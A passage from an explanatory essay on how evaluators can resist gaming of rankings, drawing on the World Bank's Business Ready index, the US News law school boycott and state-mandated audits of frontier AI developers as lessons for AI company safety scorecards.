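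They also suggested that nobody outside the team should see the ranks until the report was final. In 2017 Kim's office had China's rank 20 days before publication, which left time to change it. But such an embargo also prevents the governments and companies being ranked from pointing out mistakes before publication. An evaluator of AI companies can mostly avoid this problem by sending each company the evidence about it, without the grade, and asking for corrections.

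They also suggested reconsidering short-term contracts. Secure jobs are expensive for a small nonprofit, but a funder could provide some of the same protection with a multi-year grant that doesn't depend on the results.

Business Ready has no overall rank, but journalists soon made their own rankings. In *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, Lawder told Reuters readers that Hungary, Estonia and Singapore had taken the "top spots" in the three categories. Report, an Azerbaijani news agency, put its country 32nd for regulation, with 71.92 points, in *World Bank evaluates Azerbaijan for first time under B-READY* (2025). The Bank averages the three pillar scores when it compares business conditions with labour productivity, and anyone could rank countries by that average. Unofficial rankings are less prominent than an official one and lack the Bank's authority, which may be enough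 to reduce the pressure on staff.

Some critics say the new index is only a more fragmented ranking and harder to interpret, Asia Times reports. That objection is close to the old argument for a simple number. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank embarks on pilot phase of Business Ready project* (2024) describes the index as "label washing" that keeps the "private-sector first" agenda of Doing Business. Better procedures can't answer this criticism, because it concerns what the Bank chose to measure.

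### Changing the indicators

An evaluator can make gaming harder by changing what it scores. After the first round of Business Ready, the World Bank added some indicators and dropped others because scores hardly varied, too few experts could answer, or questions overlapped, according to its *Development of B-READY Project*. An indicator doesn't help distinguish countries if they all score the same on it. But if they all score well partly because the index counts the practice, dropping the indicator gives them one less reason to continue it.

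New indicators also break the comparison with earlier years. The World Bank warns that a different score in 2025 may reflect a reform, wider data or a refined method. The best fix is to score the year of the change under both the old and new methods. Suppose a country scores 60 in the first year and 62 in the second under the old method, then 55 in the second year and 58 in the third under the new one. From the published scores alone (60, 55 and 58), a reader would think the country had slipped by 2 points. The overlap shows a gain of 2 points and then 3, though adding them assumes that a point means much the same on both scales. The Foundation Model Transparency Index could have separated new secrecy from stricter indicators by also scoring its thirteen companies on the old list in 2025, though that would have taken the researchers a great deal of extra work.

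An evaluator could also select indicators at random. For example, it could publish 60 possible indicators and, after the deadline for evidence, draw 30 by lot to score. A company that stages one practice to raise its score would have only a 50% chance of getting credit for it, while a company with good practices throughout would score about the same whichever 30 were drawn. However, random selection adds luck to the scores, which makes the ranking of companies with close scores even less reliable.

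### Several rankings at once

*Strength in Numbers?* (Sauder and Espeland, 2006) argues that several rankings do less harm than one, as suggested by the greater freedom of business schools, which have several. A government or school also gains less from pressuring one of six evaluators, and the evaluators may not all neglect the same things.

Readers learn more from several rankings if they average them than if the ranked school chooses which one they see. If six rankings are equally noisy and their errors are independent, averaging them cuts the error by 59%. But a school that advertises only its best result will look, on average, about 1.27 standard errors better than it is. Arena's critics worried that choosing the best of several noisy results would inflate scores in the same way.

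Companies and governments may also favour the most lenient evaluator by giving it data and interviews and ignoring stricter ones. The problem is worse when they pay the evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and could take their business to a more lenient agency. AI companies don't choose whether the Future of Life Institute or SaferAI grades them, and neither Meta nor Google DeepMind has publicly drawn much attention to the scorecard that rates it more favourably. This could change if customers began to ask for a grade and companies could pay for one.

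### The law school boycott

On 16 November 2022 Yale's law school, which had come first in every US News ranking, said it would stop giving data to the magazine. Harvard's followed the same day, and dozens more over the next few months. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, argued that the formula penalised schools for supporting public-interest careers and for giving aid to students in need.

US News kept the ranking and changed the formula. It ranked every school on public data, mainly the figures that the American Bar Association requires, along with its own reputation surveys. It dropped spending per student and gave full credit for long-term fellowships that schools fund for their graduates. The weights in the 2023 edition were very different from those that Espeland and Sauder had studied:

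| Component | Earlier formula | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity | 25% | 10% |
| Jobs and bar exam results | 20% | 58% |
| Faculty and library resources | 15% | 7% |

The boycott reduced some distortions. Old ranks now influence new ones less through the reputation surveys, and schools have less reason to use scholarships to attract students with high test scores. But jobs and bar results count for almost three times as much, which probably strengthened another distortion, because schools now gain more from the tactics their careers offices had used to improve their figures.

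Refusing the US News survey didn't free schools from the ranking. US News postponed the 2023 edition after schools sent it many questions about their data, and it said some of the interest came from schools that had refused the survey. Yale and Stanford then tied for first place.

Yale could refuse because nobody would think it was hiding a bad result, but a 90th-place school that refused alone would have looked evasive. The three leading AI companies could bargain similarly with the Future of Life Institute by refusing its survey together. The Institute would still have their published documents and the models themselves, but it would lose most of its evidence on internal whistleblowing rules. As with the law schools, a boycott is weaker where companies must publish the information anyway.

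### Audits that the law requires

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes beyond publication. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. xAI could stop answering the Institute's survey and lose only some points, but a company that refuses a required audit breaks the law. A duty that applies to every large developer also removes the advantage of skipping the work. A ranking can do that only if customers or investors punish companies that skip it. A duty to report serious incidents, such as the one in California's SB 53, makes it risky for a company to stay silent, even when reporting would lower its grade.

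Legal duties also have weaknesses. A law takes longer to revise than an indicator, companies lobby over its terms, and it has limited reach over foreign developers. Few people have the skills to audit an advanced AI developer, and many of them would like to work for one. If a developer can choose and pay its auditor, as companies do for their accounts, it can look for a lenient one, as the mortgage banks could.

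An audit of whether a company follows its own safety framework would also favour companies that promise little. Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, so an auditor who compared its conduct with the current policy would find no breach of that promise. An index can mark down the weaker policy, although the AI Safety Index gave Anthropic's framework a higher grade in its next edition. The two methods work better together because evaluators can judge how demanding a framework is and auditors can check whether the company follows it. If the auditors' findings became public, the Institute could score them too. The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away, and until then the Institute has to trust most of what companies report about their internal practices.
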